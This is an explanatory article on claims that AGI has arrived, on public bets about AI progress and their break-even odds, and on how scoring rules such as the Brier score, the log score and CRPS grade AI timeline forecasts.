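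The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when the Society wrote. If the proof holds, nobody can dismiss the problem as an obscure one that the right expert could easily have solved, and the result might count towards the superhuman level that Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary. Even then, it would be evidence about the internal model rather than about Astra.

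Independent experts were unconvinced by the claims about Astra, for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, but Chen and colleagues would reply that a few such failures don't matter, because they require success at almost all tasks, not every one. Walsh also thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, since the "G" stands for "general".

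Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The charter's "economically valuable work" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That reason supports only a verdict of "undecided", since without a stable definition nobody can establish that Astra falls short either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

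### What the AAAI survey asked

Two experts in a news article can't show what AI researchers in general believe. A much larger group answered a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), but the question was different. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to Teun van der Weij, there were 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

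The 76% of researchers were judging a method, not whether AGI already exists. Their answers also don't show that they think AGI is far away, since someone could expect a new approach to produce it soon. Landymore's article, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, describes the question correctly, but its headline goes further than the answers do, because a method can fail to reach AGI and still be worth a great deal of money.

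The report appeared in March 2025, almost a year before the article in Nature and eighteen months before Astra. Applying its result to Astra also requires deciding whether Astra is a scaled-up version of early 2025 approaches. Developers have increasingly trained models by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers, and a respondent might have regarded this method as a current approach or as something new.

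## Public wagers: terms, odds and results

Someone who answers a survey, or tells a reporter that AGI has arrived, usually loses no money if they are wrong. In a wager, both sides risk money and write down beforehand what would settle the question. Three wagers on AI have unusually full published terms. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by a set date. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on whether AI would master at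 least eight of ten tasks.

### Odds and break-even probability

The odds of a bet determine how confident someone has to be before taking it makes financial sense. A bettor who risks an amount $L$ to win an amount $W$, and who wins with probability $p$, comes out ahead on average if $pW$ is larger than $(1-p)L$. The break-even probability is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L + W}$$

Brundage owes $20,000 if AI masters fewer than eight tasks, and Marcus owes $2,000 if it masters eight or more. At these stakes, Brundage breaks even on average if the probability of AI mastering at least eight tasks is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

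| Bettor | Wins if | Risks | Stands to win | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor | No machine passes the Turing test by the end of 2029 | Equal stakes | Equal stakes | 50% |
| Brundage | AI masters at least 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Marcus | AI masters fewer than 8 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | AI reaches at most 1 of 7 milestones by 1 January 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
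| Barnett and Besiroglu | AI reaches at most 1 of 7 by 1 January 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% |

Readers can infer from a bet only that the bettor probably thinks their chance of winning is above the break-even point, not how far above. Marcus would break even with a 9% chance of winning, so even someone 85% sure that Brundage would win should have been glad to take Marcus's side. Marcus and Brundage added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

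Barnett's 2030 bet is a clearer example, because he said when he made it that he was more likely than not to lose. He took it anyway because, at the odds offered, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. A few months later, after a Google model did unexpectedly well on one of the benchmarks, he put his chances of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which gave both bets an expected value of zero.

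A bet can also fail to test the claim that prompted it. Barnett and Besiroglu offered their 2030 bet in response to a LessWrong post that gave a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. A commenter objected that anyone taking the other side needed to be 75% sure of winning, so someone who believed the 30% figure had no obvious reason to accept. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that anyone who expected AGI so soon should think it very likely that AI would reach two of them first. That is true of someone who expects AGI by then, but someone who gives it only a 30% chance can consistently give the milestones less than 75%.

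### Why stakes reveal belief imperfectly

The formula assumes that bettors care about the money, value it equally whenever they receive it and have no other reason to bet. Public wagers on AI rarely meet all three conditions.

Kapor and Kurzweil registered their bet with Long Bets, a service of the Long Now Foundation. Wired reported in 2002 that the stakes count as charitable donations from the day the parties make the bet. The outcome decides only who receives the money. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, all bets on the site are at even odds, so Kapor could not have used the odds to show whether he was 55% or 99% sure.

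Marcus and Brundage both pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charity. Suppose that both would have donated the same sums without the bet, and that Brundage thinks Marcus's favourite charity does 90% as much good per dollar as his own. If Brundage loses, his $20,000 does $2,000 less good. If he wins, Marcus's $2,000 does $200 more. The ratio is still ten to one, so he still needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, but he is risking the equivalent of $2,000 rather than $20,000.

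**Publicity.** In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Others raised the pool to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) conceded that this was "chump change" to Musk and argued that the point was to make influential people stand by their claims. Musk did not reply. His silence is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast, because he is so rich that he would gain almost nothing from winning, and losing would embarrass him. The writer Freddie deBoer was equally open about his motive, writing in the subtitle of *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he made the offer to get scepticism taken seriously.

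A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that the 2030 bet returned only 33% after nearly eight years, less than one could expect from an index fund. At 7% a year, $1,500 would grow to about $2,500, while a winning bettor would end up with $2,000. At that rate, even someone certain of winning should have refused the bet if it required a deposit. The published terms don't mention one, so the complaint seems to apply only to people who would have set the money aside. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a series of two-year contracts.

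Delay is a bigger problem for bets on disaster, since nobody could collect winnings after the end of the world. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a solution in which the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such bets with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, in 2017 and with Greg Colburn in 2026. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

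Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even for both men if the chance of the end of the world is 50%. But the bet is a loan, with interest of at least about 19% a year above inflation. Colburn wouldn't have had to repay an ordinary bank loan after the end of the world either, so one at 10% would have served him better however pessimistic he was. Commenters had made much the same point to Barnett and Besiroglu. Colburn may have been unable to get a cheaper loan, but with $250 at stake it seems more likely that he wanted to show he meant what he said.

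**Risk.** People also dislike large losses more than they like equally large gains. Someone with $30,000 in savings who gets the same benefit from every doubling of wealth would need to be about 94% sure to accept Brundage's terms, instead of 91%. This aversion hardly matters for small stakes.

### Kapor and Kurzweil: a two-hour Turing test

Kapor and Kurzweil staked $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which specify much of what Turing left open.

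A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it. Those two members choose a third to represent a middle position, or the Long Now Foundation chooses if they can't agree. The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people who compete with the machine. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text for two hours each, a total of 24 hours across the three judges. The machine and the foils may all lie about their lives.

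The machine has to meet two conditions:

- Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the machine human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Both conditions are sensible protections. The ranking guards against a trusting judge who calls everyone human, because that judge still has to put the candidates in order. With the ranking condition alone, a machine that every judge had identified could still pass if the judges also mistook two of the people for machines and ranked them below it.

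The chance of meeting the verdict condition follows from how convincing the machine is. If each judge independently calls it human with probability $p$, exactly two do so with probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and all three with probability $p^3$. The sum is

$$P(\text{at least two of three}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Chance that each judge calls the machine human | Chance that at least two of three do |
|---|---|
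| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

The third row uses the rate at which judges recognised real people as human in Jones and colleagues' two-party experiment. At that rate, a real person would fail the verdict condition about one time in four.

The ranking condition is harder still. Suppose the judges find the machine as human as the foils, so that it is equally likely to take any of the four places. If no two candidates tie on median rank, as when the judges all agree on the order, the machine has to finish first or second, and its chance is 50%. Ties count in the machine's favour. If the three judges each rank the candidates at random and independently of one another, ties raise its chance to 9/16, or about 56%.

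A machine indistinguishable from people would therefore have at best a 56% chance of passing a trial, because it must meet the ranking condition as well as the verdict condition. To be very likely to pass, it would have to seem more human than most humans. GPT-4.5 did so in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, but two hours of questioning gives a judge far more chances to catch a contradiction.

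How repeated trials are combined could matter more than any of this. Each official session consists of at least three trials, and the general rules don't cover how to combine the results. With three independent trials and a 50% chance of passing each, a machine has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once, a 50% chance of passing at least twice and a 12.5% chance of passing all three. Kurzweil wins under the final clause if a computer passes "as described above", and the preceding text describes a single trial, so one pass might be enough. But the additional trials would then only give the machine more chances to pass. The committee may write more detailed rules, but the parties or their representatives hold two of its three seats, so the third member could decide the matter.

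The definition of a human may also cause trouble. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, even "externally". In 2002 this presumably ruled out foils with a computer beside them. By 2029 the committee will have to decide whether it also rules out people who use chatbots every day, and make sure that no foil consults one during the interviews.

Some of the arguments that the two men published with their bet have held up better than others. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from bodily experience and is never written down. He concluded that a clever judge would expose a machine that had learnt from books by asking about "the quintessentially human". In Jones and Bergen's experiment, however, questions about human experiences were among the least useful to the judges. But those judges had minutes,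 not hours, and few were as intent on exposing the machine as the judges Kapor imagined.

Kurzweil expected success to come from studying the brain, eventually with scanners the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries. Language models were not developed this way. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date but wrong about much of the reasoning, which does not affect the payout.

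The bet remains open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that after Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014, Kurzweil posted his own conversation with the chatbot and found it lacking. He rejected a claim that would have helped his side, which is some evidence of his good faith. By October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

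### Marcus and Brundage: ten tasks

Marcus took the ten tasks from two earlier lists of his own. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that advances in robot hardware would not decide the result. They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as close to the limit of human ability. The grouping below follows the order of their list.

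| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without fabrications; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
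| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The two men will agree on a panel of judges and give it broad discretion. The judges must decide what is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. This stops Marcus from winning just because there is no market for machine-written obituaries, but it may force the judges to guess what somebody could have built. The terms allow some tailoring, but not a different system for each task.

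AI may fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. If it succeeds at only one, it must also complete all seven tasks outside those three. Literary prize juries disagree about human books, and the Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up. The panel has to judge a machine's novel or theory within months, so the panelists' taste could easily decide who wins.

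It is possible to work out roughly how confident Brundage had to be about those three. Suppose the other seven tasks each have a 97% chance of success and all ten outcomes are independent. To reach his 91% break-even, he would need about a 66% chance on each of the prize-calibre tasks. At 50% each, his overall chance drops to 80%, and the bet is a bad one. (The outcomes are surely not independent, because one very capable system might do everything on the list, so these figures only show the scale of the demand.)

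Even some of the less glamorous tasks are strict. The parties relaxed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The proofs should rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that a system can reach with limited extra reading. One proposed test requires a system to succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas. A system that handles any given paper 95% of the time would pass that test only 36% of the time.

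The blogger Scott Alexander thought Brundage had given Marcus overly favourable terms. In a passage reproduced under *Miles Brundage* on a wiki about his blog, he points out that Marcus publicly dismisses current AI as mostly hype, while the bet asks for Nobel-calibre discoveries. He worries that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but just miss the Pulitzer standard, and that Marcus would then claim victory. AI would have to fail two more tasks for Marcus to win, since missing one would leave nine successes. But the underlying complaint is sound, because Marcus could win even if AI astonished everybody, and his win would then be no evidence for his usual claims about AI.

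Marcus's earlier offer to Musk supports the complaint. In 2022 he proposed that AI would have to meet three of five conditions to count as AGI. The bet with Brundage includes all of those conditions except the cooking task. A machine could therefore meet the 2022 standard without doing any of the prize-calibre work and still be far short of the eight successes in the new bet. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open whether a machine with six might also be general.

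Forecasters were much less confident than Brundage from the start. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If that was right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

The panel has not yet had to rule. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on 2 September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, and he wrote just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to the video-game task, but that task covers "almost any new video game", which is much broader than small puzzles on a coloured grid. OpenAI's announcement that Astra helped to formalise a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is relevant to the proof task, but this is only one proof, and a more capable model wrote it. AI may solve at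 least one task by the deadline even if Marcus wins comfortably.

### Barnett and Besiroglu: seven milestones and an early concession

Barnett and Besiroglu chose milestones that people could check, mostly benchmark scores, and wrote long instructions for disputed cases. The dishwashing robot, for example, was allowed to break dishes in fewer than 1% of trials, and if the parties couldn't agree, they would email the paper or video's lead author. Two people accepted. Tomás B., a forum member, took the even bet on 2026 for $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030.

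Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. Barnett thought he would almost certainly lose under the terms, though not that he already had, and that any win would come from a technicality. He was also tired of people declaring his defeat in advance.

He explained that he had relied on what others wrote about MATH, a set of competition problems, and that when he finally downloaded it, he found most of the questions were routine. The best earlier score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, which made the benchmark look far harder than it was. He made similar mistakes about almost every other milestone.

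| Milestone | Barnett's later opinion | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Too easy, since guessing earns 25% | Unclear; average scores were well above 80%, but the condition applies to each task |
| One training run with over $10^{30}$ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have got there | Unclear; it depends on outside estimates |
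| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Too easy, since about 80% of the problems are routine | Probably met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | A poor benchmark, since wrong programs could pass its tests | Unclear |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Others had exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably handles the dishes at near-human speed | Still seems a fair prediction | No public evidence that it was met |
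| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Too low a standard | No public evidence that it was met |

The takers needed two milestones to win. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal score. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model scored about 95% on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

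The terms exclude results from models that had seen test questions in training. A commenter on the original offer cited evidence that models do worse when someone changes the numbers in MATH problems. Another replied that new numbers can make a problem harder for anyone, since authors choose the original numbers to work out neatly. The losing side could have disputed the result for months on these grounds, but on a reasonable reading of the terms, the takers would have won the 2026 bet in July 2025. Barnett conceded 28 months before that, and Besiroglu 19 months before.

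Conceding early avoided an argument over the result and was almost certainly correct in this case, but it replaced the written criterion with the loser's own forecast. Two people with the same bet and the same evidence conceded nine months apart, so the dates reflect their temperaments at least as much as AI progress. Helm-Burger, whose bet still had almost seven years to run, accepted Barnett's money but reserved the right to reverse the result if the world turned out better than he expected.

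Other disputes over wording began within a year. In March 2023, when the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer, a commenter suggested that it might meet the $1 billion condition. Barnett answered that the condition referred to the cost of a single training run, not the price of the machine. A third forum member had offered to take the 2030 bet, provided it would be void if the leading developers deliberately slowed down. It then emerged that GPT-4 had existed since the previous August and that OpenAI had spent the months before its release evaluating it. When someone asked whether this was a deliberate slowdown, the member who had made the offer admitted to being confused about it.

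### Four other bets

A sceptic won the oldest well-known wager on AI. In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined McCarthy's side, bringing the total to £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ points to 1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to the program Deep Thought, so he would have lost the same bet if its deadline had been 1990.

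Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded probabilities instead of staking money. They disagreed about whether AI progress would come in sudden jumps, and in 2021 they looked for a prediction that would separate them. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. The gold-standard result in 2025 favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of about two:

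$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained much less, since 0.92/0.84 is only about 1.1. Both men had thought AI success unlikely, so the result counts somewhat against both of their models. Christiano had also put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem in the paper at less than 4%. The 2025 systems solved the other five problems but missed that one.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on the shoulder of a woman in a library. The program had to get at least three of five scenes right, with ten attempts at each. Alexander announced after three months that he had won, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions. He claimed victory again in 2025 with images from GPT-4o,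 which drew the scenes much more convincingly. His first announcement shows the opposite danger to early concession, which is that a person who expects to win can see success in a borderline picture. An independent judge would have prevented that.

In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would get As on at least five of six exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. One A wasn't enough to settle the bet, but Caplan acknowledged his surprise, and he already looked likely to lose with almost six years left. Barnett had conceded another bet about AI progress the same month.

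### What so few bets can show

The side that expected faster progress did better in all three recent contests that are clearly over: Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, the Olympiad and Alexander's pictures. Three wins out of three give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 100% for how often that side wins such contests. The real uncertainty is wider, because this interval is calculated as if the three contests were independent. They covered roughly the same years, and the same surge in the ability of large neural networks helped decide them.

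The bettors are not a random sample either. Two people bet only if they disagree, trust each other to pay and can agree on terms. Those terms tend to be about things that are easy to count. Gwern notes that Long Bets gains only a few predictions a year, and that many of those are not serious. Famous people mostly decline. Marcus says he has twice offered to bet Musk $1 million and that Musk did not respond to either offer. The first was over an April 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025, and the second was over a similar forecast for 2027.

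People may refuse a bet even when they believe their own forecast. After Barnett conceded, a commenter wondered why so few of the dozens or hundreds of LessWrong members who expected AGI soon had taken such favourable odds, and whether they believed what they said. Barnett suspected that most people, like him, had not examined the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak they were. Sincere people would also have had other reasons not to bet, such as the low return and the difficulty of enjoying the money if the pessimists were right.

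Barnett learnt from the bets that a benchmark's reputation can be badly wrong and that writing good terms is "really damn hard". He did not conclude that his opponents had been right about AGI. One commenter told him that, having lost so early, he should now accept the forecast of dangerous AI within three to seven years, but reaching two milestones quickly is consistent with many views about what comes next. Barnett answered that his estimate depended on what people meant by AGI. Over two years, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically changes human life.

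## How forecasts of AI timelines are scored

A bet shows little beyond each side's belief that its chances of winning are above the break-even point. A forecaster states a probability, but one outcome can't show whether that probability was right, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Forecasting sites therefore grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

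### Scoring a deadline

Suppose two forecasters, Asha and Ben, consider whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by the end of 2028. Asha says 80% and Ben says 30%. Write $p$ for the stated probability and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error,

$$(p - o)^2$$

so lower is better. For a set of questions, as *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* explains, it is the mean of the squared errors. It runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete failure, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

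The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability $p$, the score is $\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
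| Asha (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Ben (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Asha scores better under both rules if the event happens, and Ben scores better if it doesn't. If the true chance was 50%, Ben's forecast was closer, but Asha would still beat him half the time. A single question is therefore weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

The log and Brier scores differ most on extreme forecasts. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst Brier score is 1. Metaculus prefers the log score because this sensitivity encourages good forecasts of unlikely but important events. It accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid infinite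 penalties.

### Why honesty pays

A simpler rule, giving forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on the actual outcome, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. The honest forecast for rolling a six is about 17%, which scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the expected score is

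$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$. If Asha believes the probability is 80%, reporting 80% gives her an expected score of 0.16, and reporting 95% raises it to about 0.18.

Because of the second term, even a perfectly honest and well-informed forecaster also can't expect a score of 0. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* gives the same 0.16 for 80% forecasts that come true 80% of the time. A forecaster who answers easy questions will get better scores than an equally skilled one who answers hard questions.

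Reporting honest probabilities is the best strategy only for a forecaster who wants the highest expected score. In a contest with one prize, a forecaster who is behind may have a better chance of winning with an extreme forecast. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and calls this method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. Questions about AI may not be independent enough, because one very capable model could settle many of them at once.

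### Scoring a distribution over dates

Timeline forecasters usually spread their probability over many dates. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that the event will have happened by time $t$, and $T$ for the time when it does happen. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge T]\right)^2 dt$$

where the bracketed term $\mathbf{1}[t \ge T]$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. At each moment $t$, the squared quantity is the Brier score for the deadline $t$, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. Lower is better. If someone names a single date with complete certainty, the CRPS is simply the number of years by which they miss.

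Suppose that Asha now spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2026, and Ben spreads his evenly over forty.

| Event happens at the start of | Asha's CRPS | Ben's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 2050 | 17.3 years | 3.7 years |

Metaculus scores forecasts on date questions by the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual date, so probability placed a month away from that date adds no more to the score than probability placed fifty years away. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives more credit for probability placed closer to the actual date, which seems better suited to timelines, where being a month out hardly matters.

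### Forecasters who answer at different times

A person who answers a week before the deadline knows more than one who answered three years earlier. Metaculus deals with this by scoring every forecast for as long as it stands and averaging over the life of the question. Its Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If only Asha and Ben had forecast on the first question, Asha would get +98 and Ben −98 if the event happened, or −125 and +125 if it didn't. Because the score compares forecasts standing at the same moment, a latecomer gets no advantage from news that the others could also have used.

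Forecasters score 0 for the time before their first forecast. In one of Metaculus' examples, someone makes no forecast on the first day of a five-day question, then forecasts 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth, and the event happens. The example uses the Baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 to a forecast with equal probability on every outcome. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average about +27. The fourth day scores the same as the third because the 70% forecast still applied.

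When a question resolves early, Metaculus still averages a forecaster's scores up to the scheduled closing date, with zeros for the time after the answer. For example, a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve as "yes" at any time, but as "no" only in 2030. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before the answer, forecasters could gain by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later, because only their high forecasts would count if the landing came early.

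This can make a good timeline forecast look worthless. Metaculus opened *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a question about Chollet's abstract puzzles, in July 2024 and scheduled it to close at the end of 2199. The answer came that December, after 149 days out of about 64,000, and the community's Baseline score was 0.4. The highest Baseline score for a date question is 183, so even a perfect forecast could have earned only about

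$$183 \times \frac{149}{64{,}000} \approx 0.43$$

The community's median forecast was July 2026, a year and a half too late. It still scored nearly as well as the scale allowed, because forecasts were measured against an even spread over 175 years, which is very easy to beat.

### What can be scored before the event

A date forecast can't be fully scored until the event occurs, but it can be partly scored before then, because it implies a probability that the event will happen by each deadline, and the outcomes for past deadlines are known. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2030, Asha's CRPS so far is 0.21 years and Ben's is 0.01. If it still hasn't happened by the start of 2036, hers is 3.3 and his is 0.2. Her forecast has then failed outright, because she gave no probability to any later date. Ben's can't fail that way until 2066, but it can score badly much sooner if the event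 comes early.

Interim scores favour long timelines. Until human-level AI arrives, the outcome for every past deadline is "no", so the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability is always ahead. Someone who expects AI sooner could have the better forecast and still trail for years. Ten missed deadlines are also not ten independent failures, because a single arrival in 2027 would have turned nearly all of them into successes.

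The answer to Metaculus' "first general AI system" question is the date when someone first publicly described the system, which could be long before anyone judges that it qualifies. A forecast that AGI would arrive by a certain date could therefore prove correct even if nobody had recognized AGI by then.

### Dates that depend on AGI arriving

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys of experts and of "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, published a median AGI date of 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This is the experts' median on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median chance they gave to the condition itself, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, was 80%. Treating the two medians as one person's answers, which is only approximately legitimate, the unconditional chance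 of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

An unconditional median would come later, at the date by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 50%.

Date forecasts on Metaculus need much less adjustment. In an earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters put only 1.7% of their probability after the question's last date, in December 2199. In October 2026, the median forecast for this question was 8 November 2030.

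Much of the twenty-year gap between the Metaculus date and the Institute's may come from their different definitions. The Institute requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus requires it to complete four tasks, one of them physical. A machine could complete all four and still be worse at accounting than a good accountant, so someone could accept both dates without contradiction.

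### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus has a second, easier question about AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027, with about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, one unified system has to do four things that a typical university-educated person could do easily. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that language models had already met three of the four requirements.

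The mathematics clause requires a system to score at the 75th percentile of students on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, when given images of the pages. Current AI systems can almost certainly do this, since *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the clause also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. A strict reading might therefore exclude every leading model.

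The common-sense clause requires a system to score at least 90% on WinoGrande, a collection of sentences much like the one about glow sticks and jars. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes this clause and the SAT clause as long since saturated, which is probably right about what models can do. Mollick credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd Schema Challenge, but that is an older and much smaller set.

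The third clause requires a system to explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, using only the picture and the standard controls, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. A tester called whybyfire tried Operator, an early OpenAI agent for using a computer, on a simplified homemade game. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool but got stuck on a ladder until the tester explained that it should keep pressing "up". The tester concluded that AI now satisfied the clause's original intention, which is generous given the easier game and the human help. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that a current model can learn an unfamiliar game, but that benchmark doesn't test quick reactions. The clause also limits hours of play but not reading, so a model could presumably prepare with every published walkthrough.

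The Turing test clause is the most disputed. It requires a system that can reliably pass the kind of test required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of the finals in 2018. Each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges. A program indistinguishable from people would fool each judge with probability ½, and at least two of the four with probability 11/16, or 69%. It would therefore fail nearly a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to pass reliably.

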